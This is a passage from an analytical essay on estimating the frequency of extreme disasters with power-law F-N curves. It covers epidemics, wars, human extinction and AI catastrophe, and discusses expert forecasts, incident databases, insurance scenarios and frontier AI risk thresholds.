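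These return periods may be too short. The journal later published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). According to Likelier, a website about everyday odds, a coding error had roughly doubled the probabilities. Likelier is not very reliable, since it reports the paper's 38% chance of a severe pandemic within 100 years as the chance within 20 years. If the error raised the probabilities by the same factor at every epidemic size, it doesn't affect the slope.

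### COVID-19 and newer estimates

Cirillo and Taleb's list records 133,500 deaths from COVID-19, but the toll had passed seven million by the end of 2023, according to *Universal behavior of the Covid-19 tails* (2024). Refitting their model with seven million deaths gives a ξ of about 1.56, which raises α from 0.62 to 0.64. With the same change, α falls from 0.34 to 0.33 in Corral's power law. An epidemic with seven million deaths is not unusual under either fit.

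When COVID-19 had killed about a million people, Corral calculated the expected final toll in what he called only a mathematical exercise. His lognormal gave a mean of 109 million, and a power law with α below 1 gives an infinite mean. The much lower actual toll isn't evidence against either model. The same lognormal gives a median final toll of only about 4.5 million, which COVID-19 exceeded.

Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues argue in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* that curves fitted to past epidemics can mislead when the data are sparse, when many deaths went unreported, or when the risk is changing. They instead simulate many possible epidemics, using models of how diseases pass from animals to people and spread through travel, and draw the curve from the results.

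In the simulations, respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. A pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 has a 2–3% chance of occurring in any year, or once in 33 to 50 years. The modelers consider their totals a lower bound because the simulations leave out many diseases, as well as laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks.

For comparison, the epidemics on Cirillo and Taleb's list that began after 1900 killed about 580,000 people a year, excluding HIV/AIDS and counting seven million deaths for COVID-19. Population growth could account for more than half of the gap. Cirillo and Taleb calculate that the Spanish flu would kill 194 million people in today's population, which alone comes to 1.6 million a year over the same period. The rest depends on the simulation's assumptions, and the record has too few pandemics to test them at the largest sizes.

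A better historical list would still help, and the material for one may exist. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* covers 2,500 years and sorts 1,776 records into three levels by the consequences of the epidemics. To build an F-N curve from these records, someone would have to assign a range of deaths to each level and combine records that describe the same epidemic. Corral thinks historians and epidemiologists should do this work, not statisticians or physicists.

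## Extending the curve past the largest recorded disaster

The Black Death is the deadliest epidemic on Cirillo and Taleb's list. An epidemic that killed a billion people would be seven times as large, and one that killed everyone alive today would be nearly sixty times as large. To estimate how often such epidemics happen, we have to extend a fitted curve past the largest event in the record. The estimate then depends on the curve's slope, which we can measure only poorly from the record, and on how the curve ends, for which we have no data.

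### How an error in the slope grows

If the true α of a straight F-N curve is 0.1 lower than the estimate, the true share of events that kill at least N people is (N/N₀)^0.1 times the estimated share, where N₀ is the threshold. The true share is then 26% higher than the estimate at ten times the threshold, twice as high at a thousand times and 2.9 times as high at 40,000 times.

In practice, the error in α can be much larger than 0.1. Cirillo and Taleb's estimate for epidemics has a 95% range from 0.38 to 1.66. The table shows what share of epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths would reach each death toll if they followed a pure power law.

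| Deaths | α = 0.38 | α = 0.62 | α = 1.66 | Highest share divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 54% | 37% | 6.9% | 8 |
| 100 million | 9.4% | 2.1% | 0.003% | 2,800 |
| 1 billion | 3.9% | 0.5% | 0.00007% | 54,000 |

The last column overstates the uncertainty somewhat. Under a pure power law with an α of 1.66, 25 large epidemics would have only about a 1-in-2,000 chance of including one as deadly as the Black Death. The range is so wide because it comes from a generalized Pareto distribution, on which the best estimate for a billion deaths is 1.2% instead of 0.5%. With the scale fixed, the share still varies from about 5% to 0.003% across the 95% range of ξ.

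For a pure power law fitted to n events, there is a simple rule for how fast the error grows. If S is the estimated share of events that reach some size, one standard error in α (about α/√n) multiplies or divides S by

S^(−1/√n)

With 25 events, the factor is 1.9 for a disaster of a size that one event in 25 reaches, and 6.3 for a size that one event in 10,000 reaches. With 100 events, the factor of 6.3 would fall to 2.5.

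Accounting for uncertainty about α usually raises the estimated probability of the largest disasters above what the best single estimate of α would give. If we gave the three slopes in the table equal weight, the average chance of a billion deaths would be 1.5%, about three times the figure for the middle slope. Nearly all of that average comes from the flattest slope.

### Ways to end the curve

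The simplest way to end a curve is a sharp cap at H deaths, with nothing above it. The mean toll of events above N₀ is then

αN₀/(1−α) · ((H/N₀)^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − (N₀/H)^α)

This is the expected-deaths formula for a straight curve, divided by the share of events below the cap. Corral gets a mean of 18.3 million deaths using Cirillo and Taleb's slope, a threshold of 200,000 and a cap of 8 billion.

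A gradual taper instead multiplies the density by e^(−N/θ). The power law then holds approximately for tolls well below θ, and the curve falls steeply above it. This is the exponential cut-off that Shalizi recommended to Hanson.

Cirillo and Taleb use a third method, which they call a dual transformation. They convert each death toll Y into a new number Z:

Z = L − H · ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

where L is the smallest toll considered and H is the world's population, which they put at 7.7 billion. For any epidemic in the record, Z is almost the same as Y. The Black Death's 137.5 million becomes about 139 million. But half of the world's population becomes 5.3 billion, 99% becomes 35 billion, and everyone becomes infinity. Z therefore has no upper limit, so a heavy-tailed curve can describe it without predicting more deaths than there are people.

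After fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the Z values, they convert the curve back to real death tolls. The mean is

L + (H − L) · e^a · a^(1/ξ) · Γ(1 − 1/ξ, a), with a = σ/(ξH)

where σ is the scale of the fitted curve and Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, a standard integral. Cirillo and Taleb call this the "shadow mean" because it includes disasters that haven't yet appeared in the data. They report a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above 200,000, compared with an average of 13.9 million for the 25 in the record. Including the smaller epidemics, the overall mean rises from 4.9 million to 7 million.

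These figures don't seem to fit together. With the published ξ of 1.62 and scale of 1.17 million, the formula gives about 57 million. It gives 20.1 million only with a scale of about 211,000, which Cirillo and Taleb define for a curve describing all 72 epidemics rather than just the 25 large ones. If that is the scale they used, 20.1 million is the mean for the full list, and they should have compared it with that list's recorded average of 4.9 million. Either way, the fitted curve implies a mean about four times the recorded average, not one and a half times.

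### Corral's criticism

Corral objects that nothing about epidemics justifies this particular transformation. He keeps α at Cirillo and Taleb's 0.62, starts a pure power law at 200,000 deaths, and changes only how the curve ends.

| End of the curve | Mean deaths per epidemic above 200,000 |
|---|---|
| Taper with θ = 80 million | 2.7 million |
| Taper with θ = 800 million | 6.6 million |
| Taper with θ = 8 billion | 16.3 million |
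| Sharp cap at 8 billion | 18.3 million |
| Dual transformation | 26.5 million |
| Every toll above 8 billion counted as 8 billion | 29.9 million |

The dual transformation gives a higher mean than a sharp cap, although it is meant to end the curve smoothly. Corral attributes this to the events that an uncapped line would place above 8 billion deaths. The transformation moves these events to just below the cap instead of removing them as a sharp cap does, so the density rises towards infinity as the death toll approaches the world population. Half of the moved events kill more than 95% of humanity, which makes an epidemic that deadly about 17 times as likely as with a sharp cap.

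Cirillo and Taleb write that a toll near the cap has practically no chance of happening. In their model, only about one large epidemic in 700 lies above 8 billion deaths on the uncapped line. But those few account for 11.5 million of the mean of 29.9 million deaths in the last row of the table.

Corral also doubts that the world's population is the right upper limit. In statistical physics, a system's size limits how large an event inside it can grow, often to well below the size of the whole system. He expects epidemics to behave similarly, since people are spread unevenly and a disease doesn't reach everyone. To measure this limit, researchers would need to know where each victim died and compare death tolls across regions of different sizes, but the historical lists contain only totals.

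The record can rule out some of the lowest means. If α is 0.62 and θ is 80 million, the chance that 25 large epidemics would include one as deadly as the Black Death is only about 2%. If θ is 800 million, the chance is about 20%, so that taper and all the later rows remain plausible, with means ranging from 6.6 million to 29.9 million.

The remaining versions differ mainly above a billion deaths, where there are no data. Corral estimates a 1% chance that a record of 72 epidemics includes one that large, assuming a power law that starts at 1,000 deaths. The chance is about 25% on the curve that Cirillo and Taleb fitted. Even on that curve, we would have to wait about 1,700 years for a 50% chance of seeing one if large epidemics continued at their rate since 1485, and a single event would hardly be enough to establish how the curve ends.

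The slope, α, affects the mean even more than the cap does. With a sharp cap at 8 billion, lowering α from 1.66 to 0.38 raises the mean from 0.5 million to 89 million. Corral's comparison holds α fixed, so it shows only part of the uncertainty.

### Extrapolating to human extinction

Hanson shows how much the end of the curve affects the estimated risk of extinction. He starts with war deaths, using an α of 0.41, and defines a disaster's severity S as the death toll that the straight line would give it. In his first model, a disaster kills S people if S is less than the total population T, and everyone otherwise. This gives about a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction each year.

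His second model assumes that people differ in their ability to survive because of where they live, what they have stored and how healthy they are. The number of deaths D then follows

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

A disaster with S equal to T kills half the population instead of all of it. Hanson assumes that humanity needs at least 100 people living near one another to recover. For fewer than 100 people out of 8 billion to survive, S would have to be 80 million times T. The yearly chance of this is about 1 in 500,000, and the chance that no one survives is below 1 in 3 million. Both models use the same slope and historical record, but the extinction risk is at least 500 times lower in the second.

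Extrapolations for natural disasters can be checked independently against how long our species has survived. Hanson writes that earthquake deaths have the same slope as war deaths but are a third as frequent, so his first model would give earthquakes a 1-in-3,000 chance per year of killing everyone. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) conclude from our survival for at least 200,000 years that the yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. At that rate, the chance of surviving so long would be less than one in a million. The first model is therefore far too pessimistic about earthquakes, but this check doesn't help with wars, because weapons that might kill everyone are so new.

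Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) make a similar calculation in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. For attacks with biological weapons, they use an α of 0.5 and assume one attack a year. The share of attacks that kill more than five billion people is (5 billion)^−0.5, or 14 in a million. They guess that a tenth of those would lead to extinction, which gives a yearly extinction risk of 1.4 in a million. For biological warfare, they use an α of 0.41, assume one new war every two years, and multiply by a tenth twice, which gives a yearly risk of 5 in 10 million.

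The paper calls this extrapolation naive, and its results depend on where the curves start. Its curves for war and terrorism both start at one death, but the usual lists of wars start at 1,000. Starting the war curve there would raise the estimated risk 17-fold. The terrorism estimate is probably too high, because it assumes one deadly attack a year. Only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents the paper cites from 1972 to 2014 killed anyone, so that rate is probably about 40 times too high.

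The parameters for wars in Braumoeller's *Only the Dead* give each new war about a 3-in-10,000 chance of causing 8 billion battle deaths. If a new war starts every two years, the chance of at least one such war by 2100 is about 1%. Clauset's α of 0.53 gives a similar 1.3%, but the 95% range of his estimate, 0.39 to 0.67, gives chances from 9% down to 0.2%. These figures include only battle deaths, so a war that also killed many civilians could kill everyone with fewer than 8 billion battle deaths.

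In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour from Wikipedia's lists in one curve. He measured each event by the share of the world's population it killed. Since 1500, eleven events have each killed at least 1% within a decade, a rate of about 0.02 a year. Above that level, the frequency of events that kill at least a share r is roughly proportional to 1/r, so α is about 1. Events that kill at least 10% should therefore happen about 0.002 times a year, which gives about a 5% chance of one in 25 years.

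Steinhardt's extrapolation is much shorter than Hanson's, but it still rests on little data. At 0.002 a year, we would expect only one such event since 1500. With eleven events, the standard error of α is about 0.3. Steinhardt doesn't extend the line to extinction, which would be risky. With an α of 1, an event that kills everyone would occur once in 5,000 years. Lowering α by one standard error would make that once in 1,250 years, and raising it by one would make it once in 20,000.

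The curve also bends at the lower end. The line predicts 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1% of the population, but Steinhardt counts 0.08. He suggests that the lists may omit smaller disasters, or that the true curve may be lognormal. If it is lognormal, extrapolating the line would overestimate the frequency of larger events.

### Whether one process produces every size

All these extrapolations assume that extreme disasters have the same causes as ordinary ones and follow the same slope. Terrorism shows that this assumption can be fragile. Hanson cites an α of 1.4 for terrorist attacks in general, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie use 0.5 for attacks with chemical and biological weapons. When the curves are extended from one death to five billion, the share of attacks that deadly is about 500 million times smaller with the steeper slope than with the flatter one. Conventional attacks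 are more common, but not nearly enough to make up the difference. The result therefore depends mostly on which list we think a future attack belongs to, and no attack on either list killed even 5,000 people, a millionth of that toll.

Other hazards besides earthquakes have physical limits that must eventually bend the curve. A wildfire can't burn more forest than there is. For extinction, the limit comes from how widely people live. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across very different environments, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves. A war that had killed most people would also have few soldiers, factories or governments left to continue it. These are good reasons to expect the curve to bend before it reaches everyone, but they don't show where.

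The opposite worry is that the largest disasters are more common than the line predicts. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest terrorist event (Clauset and Woodard, 2012, *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*). Under a power law, the chance that the largest event is at least r times the second largest is r^−α. With an α of 1.4 and a ratio of six, that is about 8%, so the attacks are only weak evidence of a separate process.

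Better reasons to worry come from how disasters could grow. Hanson thinks a severe enough disruption could cause a social collapse, in which simultaneous failures in the supply of food, water, power and medicine kill far more people than the original disaster. New technology could also cause kinds of disaster that have no smaller version in the record. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.05% for a natural pandemic and 2% for an engineered one. They regard the answers as subjective and unreliable, but the participants clearly didn't think of engineered pandemics as a continuation of the natural curve.

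A historical record would probably not reveal a new source of much larger disasters before the first one happened. Suppose that a technology appeared 50 years ago and has since had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a billion people. There would be a 95% chance that no such disaster had happened yet, in which case the curve of past disasters would look the same as if the risk didn't exist. A good straight-line fit therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the frequency of much larger events.

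### Whether the expected toll should guide decisions

An expected toll that depends so heavily on untested assumptions may be a poor basis for decisions. The economist Martin Weitzman thought the problem was worse than having to choose a cap. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that we can never learn enough from past experience about the probabilities of extreme disasters to keep the expected loss finite.

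Suppose that the record behind an F-N curve suggests a tail exponent α of 2 but leaves a 1% chance that α is below 1. Without a cap on the death toll, the expected toll is infinite, because 1% of an infinite mean is still infinite. More data can reduce that chance but will never bring it to zero.

Weitzman's dismal theorem concerns consumption, meaning what people can buy and use. In his model, each further fall in consumption hurts more than the last, and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If people also have to learn from limited data how variable the future is, extreme losses remain likely enough to make the expected value of an extra unit of consumption infinite. A cap on physical losses doesn't solve the problem, because losing everything is infinitely bad. Weitzman gets a finite answer by adding a parameter for how much society would pay to reduce the risk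 of a civilisation-ending catastrophe, but the results depend on that parameter.

For climate change, he averaged the upper ranges of 22 studies and allowed for extra greenhouse gases from thawing soils. He estimated a 5% chance of at least 10°C of warming within about two centuries and a 1% chance of at least 20°C. He admits that these estimates are extremely crude, but argues that policy may depend more on numbers like these than on the most likely outcome.

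William Nordhaus, another economist who studies climate change, replied that the theorem needs very special conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simplified version in which the density of very low consumption levels c is proportional to c^k. A smaller k means a heavier tail of losses. If η measures how strongly people dislike risk, expected welfare is finite when

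k + 2 − η > 0

It is finite with η = 2.5 and k = 1.5, even though the tail is heavy, but not with η = 3.5 and k = 1. A heavy tail alone is therefore not enough to produce the theorem's result.

Nordhaus also rejects the assumption that losing everything is infinitely bad. Suppose $10 trillion would deflect an asteroid that might destroy all consumption. According to Weitzman's formula, we should pay even if the chance of impact were one in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves this way, and one that did would soon spend everything on the first tiny risk it noticed.

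Nordhaus distinguishes between problems where the answer converges as we include rarer events and problems where it never does. An F-N curve with an α below 1 and a fixed cap is the first kind, even though its largest events matter a great deal. He concludes that nobody has yet found a convincing real example of the second kind. He looked at past collapses in consumption and found that their tail wasn't heavy enough.

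His most useful point is that Weitzman's theorem includes no policy choices. A risk can dominate the expected loss and still be irrelevant to a decision if none of the options would change it. For example, if no asteroid defence could stop the largest asteroids, those asteroids shouldn't affect how much we spend on the defence. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. That is reasonable, because a finite expected loss can still depend mostly on events that nobody has seen.

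In a commentary on pandemic predictions, Taleb (2020) rejects single-point forecasts. He calls variables with an α of 1 or less "not forecastable", and in practice applies the same warning up to an α of about 2.5. He calculates that with an α of 1.13, it would take 10^14 observations to estimate an average as reliably as one can from 30 observations of a bell curve. He recommends planning for extremes, as Dutch engineers do when they design dams for the highest sea levels rather than the average ones. He also thinks that uncertainty makes precaution an easier choice, and gives the example of a passenger who should get off a plane if they doubt the pilot's skill.

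The shadow mean is hard to reconcile with this advice, because it is a single number that depends almost entirely on the unobserved tail. Corral also advises against calculating the mean. But avoiding a risk is an easy choice only if the alternative is safe and cheap. When every option leads to deaths or costs money, people still have to decide how much to spend on each, which requires at least a rough comparison of expected harm.

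Such a comparison can sometimes hold even when the mean is very uncertain. Suppose a government can pay either for disease surveillance that prevents 10% of epidemics of every size, or for extra hospitals that halve the deaths in epidemics with tolls below 10 million and do nothing in larger ones. With an α of 0.62, the hospitals save about 0.56 million lives per large epidemic. Surveillance saves 1.8 million with a sharp cap, 3 million if we count every toll above 8 billion as 8 billion, and 0.66 million with a taper at 800 million. It saves fewer lives than the hospitals only with the taper at 80 million, which fits badly with the Black Death. If α is 1.66, however, the hospitals save more than four times as many lives as surveillance. A better estimate of the slope would therefore help with this decision more than a better theory of the cap.

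## AI catastrophe: drawing a curve without a record of large events

For epidemics, a list of 72 events narrows the range of plausible slopes at least a little, but AI has no such list. Databases of AI incidents hold more than a thousand entries, none of them a catastrophe on the scale of a great earthquake or epidemic, and the usual severity figure is a grade instead of a death toll. The right-hand end of an F-N curve for AI therefore has to come from forecasts, imagined scenarios or a theory of how AI systems fail.

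### What the incident databases contain

The AI Incident Database collects reports from the public and specialists. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs a tracker that uses a language model to grade the harm in each incident. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed a copy from June 2026 with 1,498 incidents. Malicious actors account for 567 of them, failures and limitations of AI systems for 314, discrimination and toxic content for 243, and misinformation for 196. Each incident has grades from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm.

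Grades rank incidents but don't measure how far apart they are. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a grade of 1 and ten have a grade of 5. If each grade means a loss ten times as large as the one below, the curve falls from about 1,498 incidents at grade 1 or above to ten at grade 5, which gives an α of about 0.54. If each grade means a hundredfold increase, α is about 0.27, and if it means a doubling, α is about 1.8. The slope for the same incidents can therefore fall on either side of −1, depending on the assumed spacing. Giudici and colleagues avoid treating the gaps between grades as equal.

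The top grades are also very wide. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level scale that draws on the same earlier taxonomy as the tracker. Its "substantial" level covers 1 to 99 casualties, and its "severe" level goes up to a million deaths. The tracker gives a 4 for direct physical harm to a 2018 incident that harmed the passengers and crew of an aeroplane. On the five-level scale, a 4 could mean a hundred deaths or 900,000. The highest level, in MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, runs from a million deaths to a threat to humanity's existence, which is the whole range that matters for a catastrophe.

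Giudici and colleagues also rank the kinds of harm by an index of concentration. The index measures how strongly incidents cluster in a single grade, not whether a few incidents cause most of the damage. Environmental harm ranks first because nearly all incidents did very little of it. Its index is 0.461, and it would be 0.462 if every incident had the same grade.

MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that reports are voluntary, that the sample is somewhat biased, and that the grades leave out harms that build up over many events, such as lost jobs.

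Even exact death tolls would leave the curve uncertain for very large events. Suppose the database had 100 fatal incidents that fitted a power law from one death upward, with an estimated α of 1.0 and a standard error of 0.1. Changing α by one standard error would change the estimated share of incidents that kill at least 800 million people by a factor of about eight. This assumes that the power law holds over almost nine orders of magnitude.

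### A slope from two forecasts

Two points are enough to calculate a slope. If forecasters give one probability that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity and another that it kills everyone, the second event is ten times as large, so

α = log₁₀(probability of catastrophe / probability of extinction)

With 12% and 3%, for illustration, α is log₁₀ 4, or 0.60. That would be a flat curve, close to the one for wars.

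The newest probabilities come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in May and June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the survey. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' overall figures and the median forecast of four leading AI models.

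The panel's published highlights don't include a probability of extinction, so the last column below shows the figure of roughly 3% for this century that Saeri and colleagues cite from an older tournament.

| AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | α, with 3% for extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 0.22 |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | impossible |
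| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.52 |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% | 0.61 |

The second row gives extinction a higher probability than catastrophe, which is impossible because the catastrophe category includes extinction. Different people made the two forecasts, four years apart and under different assumptions. The other rows also pair mismatched forecasts, even though their slopes look reasonable.

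A better comparison uses two answers from the 2026 survey. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. An F-N curve plots frequencies, so we convert each probability p to an expected number of events, −ln(1 − p). This gives 0.97 smaller events and 0.020 catastrophes. From 50 deaths to 800 million, α is about 0.23.

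Even this slope doesn't reflect only deaths, because the smaller event can qualify through damage alone. Other surveys also mix deaths with money, at very different rates. The expert panel's question pairs $100 billion with 50 deaths, while the study by Saeri and colleagues pairs the same sum with a million deaths. In the AI models' forecasts of smaller harms, $220 billion counts the same as 100,000 deaths. In each case, the answer depends mostly on whichever condition is easier to meet.

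This may help explain why two panels of experts gave surprisingly similar probabilities to events of very different severity. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds of anonymous ratings. The experts gave a 21.5% chance that, under current practices, dangerous AI capabilities alone would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, meaning a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to institutions. The forecasting panel gave at most a 25% chance, by 2031, of an event with only 50 deaths or the same financial loss.

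The estimated probability also depends on which average is used. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Disempowerment need not kill anyone, so neither figure is strictly a point on a curve of deaths.

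Taking medians can also produce a slope that matches none of the forecasters' own. Suppose three forecasters put the probabilities of catastrophe and extinction at 20% and 2%, 10% and 5%, and 1% and 0.5%. Their individual values of α are 1, 0.3 and 0.3, but the median probabilities, 10% and 2%, give an α of 0.7.

The groups are also small. According to Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, the older tournament, held in 2022, had 169 forecasters, 89 of them experts.

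Neither the height of the curve nor its slope is settled. The AI models' forecasts imply a catastrophe rate of about 0.11% a year until 2030, 0.29% a year from 2030 to 2050, and 0.14% a year for the rest of the century. An F-N curve has only one frequency for each size, so it can't show these changes over time. It also suits extinction badly, because extinction can happen only once.

### Scenarios with prices attached

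Insurers already estimate losses from disasters that have never happened. The US government, under a terrorism insurance programme, asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb in central Atlanta containing 100 pounds of TNT and a large amount of radioactive caesium. It specified the street corner, the wind speed and the area of contamination. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) wants the government to run the same exercise for severe AI risks.

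*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that could produce a curve without a record of large events. One team writes detailed stories of AI catastrophes. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers then combine the estimates, and the process repeats. The paper divides possible events into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. Each round moves some events from the third group into the second, so the estimate no longer depends on past events alone.

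Their starting point is a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process. Events arrive at random at a constant average rate, and each causes a loss drawn from the same distribution, independently of the others. To get an F-N curve from scenarios, we add up the yearly probabilities of all those that kill at least N people, as engineers do for a chemical plant. Here is an invented example:

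| Scenario | Chance per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of a hospital network | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Long collapse of a power grid | 1 in 2,000 | 1 million | 500 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 100,000 | 1 billion | 10,000 |

The pandemic accounts for 95% of the expected deaths. If the underwriters had put its probability at 1 in 10 million, it would account for 16%, and the power grid for most of the rest. No one could tell from experience which probability was right. Insurers at least know the buildings and how radioactive dust spreads in the case of the Atlanta bomb, but they would have to guess both the probability and the damage for an AI system that escapes control.

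The choice of loss distribution can also determine, before anyone writes a scenario, whether the curve has a heavy tail. The simplest model that Carpenter and colleagues describe uses exponential losses, so very large events contribute almost nothing. They extend it to a more general random process, which has a heavy tail or not depending on the sizes and probabilities that people put into it.

Carpenter and colleagues expect scenarios to limit pessimism as well as complacency, because underwriters can give an implausible story little weight. However, adding detail to a story makes it less probable while often making it seem more believable. The list of stories will also be incomplete. Engineers understood reactors much better than anyone understands advanced AI, yet the calculated curve for nuclear losses lay far below the recorded one.

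### Crossing a threshold

A theory of AI failures could give the slope without any data. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, bases such a theory on catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden jumps. A quantity c, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks on a system, varies at random. The system stays in a safe state and causes no loss while c is below a critical value c*, but jumps to a dangerous state when c rises above it.

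A heavy tail follows if the loss grows without limit as c gets closer to c* from above. Suppose the loss is proportional to

(c − c*)^−k

The loss then exceeds y only if c lands in a narrow strip just above c*, whose width is proportional to y^(−1/k). If c has a positive probability density there, the chance of landing in the strip is proportional to its width. So the loss follows a power law with α = 1/k. With k = 2, α is 0.5, and with k = 0.5, α is 2. (With k = 1, this is the earlier example of dividing 1 by a random number.)

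The difficult assumption is that barely crossing the threshold does the most harm. In Perrier's worked example, the dangerous state instead starts at zero at the threshold and grows with the square root of c − c*. The largest losses then occur only when c is far above the threshold, so their frequency depends on how often c takes extreme values. If c has a maximum, so does the loss. If c has an exponential tail and the loss is proportional to c − c*, the losses also have an exponential tail. Heavy-tailed losses then usually require a heavy tail in c, which the threshold does not produce.

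Perrier's theorem also treats the chance of a very large loss as nearly equal to the chance of crossing c*. That would be true if every crossing were catastrophic, but then the losses would not follow a power law. Perrier leaves open which real quantity corresponds to c. The model shows how AI losses could have a heavy tail but does not give a value for α.

### What follows if the largest events dominate

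The expert panel's forecasts imply that the largest catastrophes account for most expected deaths from AI, even without a fitted slope. A 2% chance that an AI catastrophe kills at least 800 million people by 2050 means at least 16 million expected deaths. Smaller AI incidents would have to kill an average of more than 600,000 people a year until 2050 to match that.

The number of incidents could fall with almost no effect on expected harm. Suppose the F-N curve is a straight line with an α of 0.6, running from one death to 8 billion. If better engineering halved the frequency of every incident with fewer than a million deaths, the number of incidents would fall by almost half, but expected deaths would fall by only 1.4%, because almost all of the expected harm comes from larger events.

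A record without an AI catastrophe would be weak reassurance. Experts gave a 0.08% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if AI progresses slowly, and 1% if it progresses rapidly. If no catastrophe happens by then, the evidence would favour the lower figure over the higher one by a factor of only 1.01, because both figures make that outcome very likely.

Insurance would have trouble too. Normally, companies that share their losses make each one's costs more predictable. But a very large total usually comes from one very large loss, so the chance that the average of n independent losses exceeds some large amount is about

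n^(1−α)

times the chance for a single company. If 100 companies pool their losses and α is 1.5, an extreme bill becomes ten times less likely for each of them. If α is 0.5, it becomes ten times more likely, at least for losses well below any cap.

AI losses may not be independent either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) states that more than 80% of deployments rely on just three model providers, so one defect could cause claims from many customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim every year. It will average ten claims a year whether or not the claims are independent. If they are independent, it will have more than 20 claims in a year less than once every 600 years. If all the customers rely on one model that has a 1% chance of failing each year, and its failure causes all the claims, the insurer will have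 no claims in most years and 1,000 about once a century.

Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer AI coverage with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030. They warn that the technology changes too fast for models based on past claims. They also say the maximum severity of incidents seems to be rising, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death cases in 2025. This is weak evidence of a trend, because a longer record of incidents usually has a higher maximum even if the underlying risk hasn't changed.

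For the largest risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control, they propose other arrangements, including a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government guarantees. In the meantime, they suggest that insurers exclude some losses that could hit many customers together. A policy limit or exclusion protects the insurer from the tail, but the people harmed still bear the loss. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so the more hopeful predictions call for some caution.

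### F-N diagrams for frontier AI

Regulators could draw a limit line for AI as they do for chemical plants. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers this for the most capable general-purpose systems. It distinguishes a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, which requires extra safety measures once a model can do something dangerous. An F-N diagram can show a risk threshold made up of several pairs of likelihood and severity.

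"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" favors risk thresholds in principle because they are defined in terms of harm itself. A capability is only a rough substitute, since the danger also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. But the paper argues that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. It recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

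Existing limits vary so widely that they offer little guidance about what to accept. According to Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. British regulators call a frequency of one in 10,000 per year unacceptable for transporting dangerous substances.

If we extend that British limit to 800 million deaths with a slope of −1, it becomes about one in 8 billion per year. The experts' 2% by 2050 is about one in 1,200 per year, more than six million times as high. Even if the forecasts were a thousand times too high, AI would still exceed the limit by a wide margin. However, nobody could ever show from a record that an AI system met such a limit, and asking people to distinguish one in 8 billion from one in 80 million would probably be pointless.

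Koessler and colleagues also worry that risk thresholds would encourage companies to produce low estimates. A flexible slope would make this easy, because raising α by 0.2 lowers the estimated frequency by a factor of 15 when a company extrapolates from 1,000 deaths to 800 million.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list the lack of historical data and the limits of expert judgment among the unsolved problems. They also note that developers apply their thresholds inconsistently, and they doubt that a single score can represent an AI risk with many interacting scenarios. An F-N curve at least avoids reducing the risk to one number.

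### Whether the argument holds

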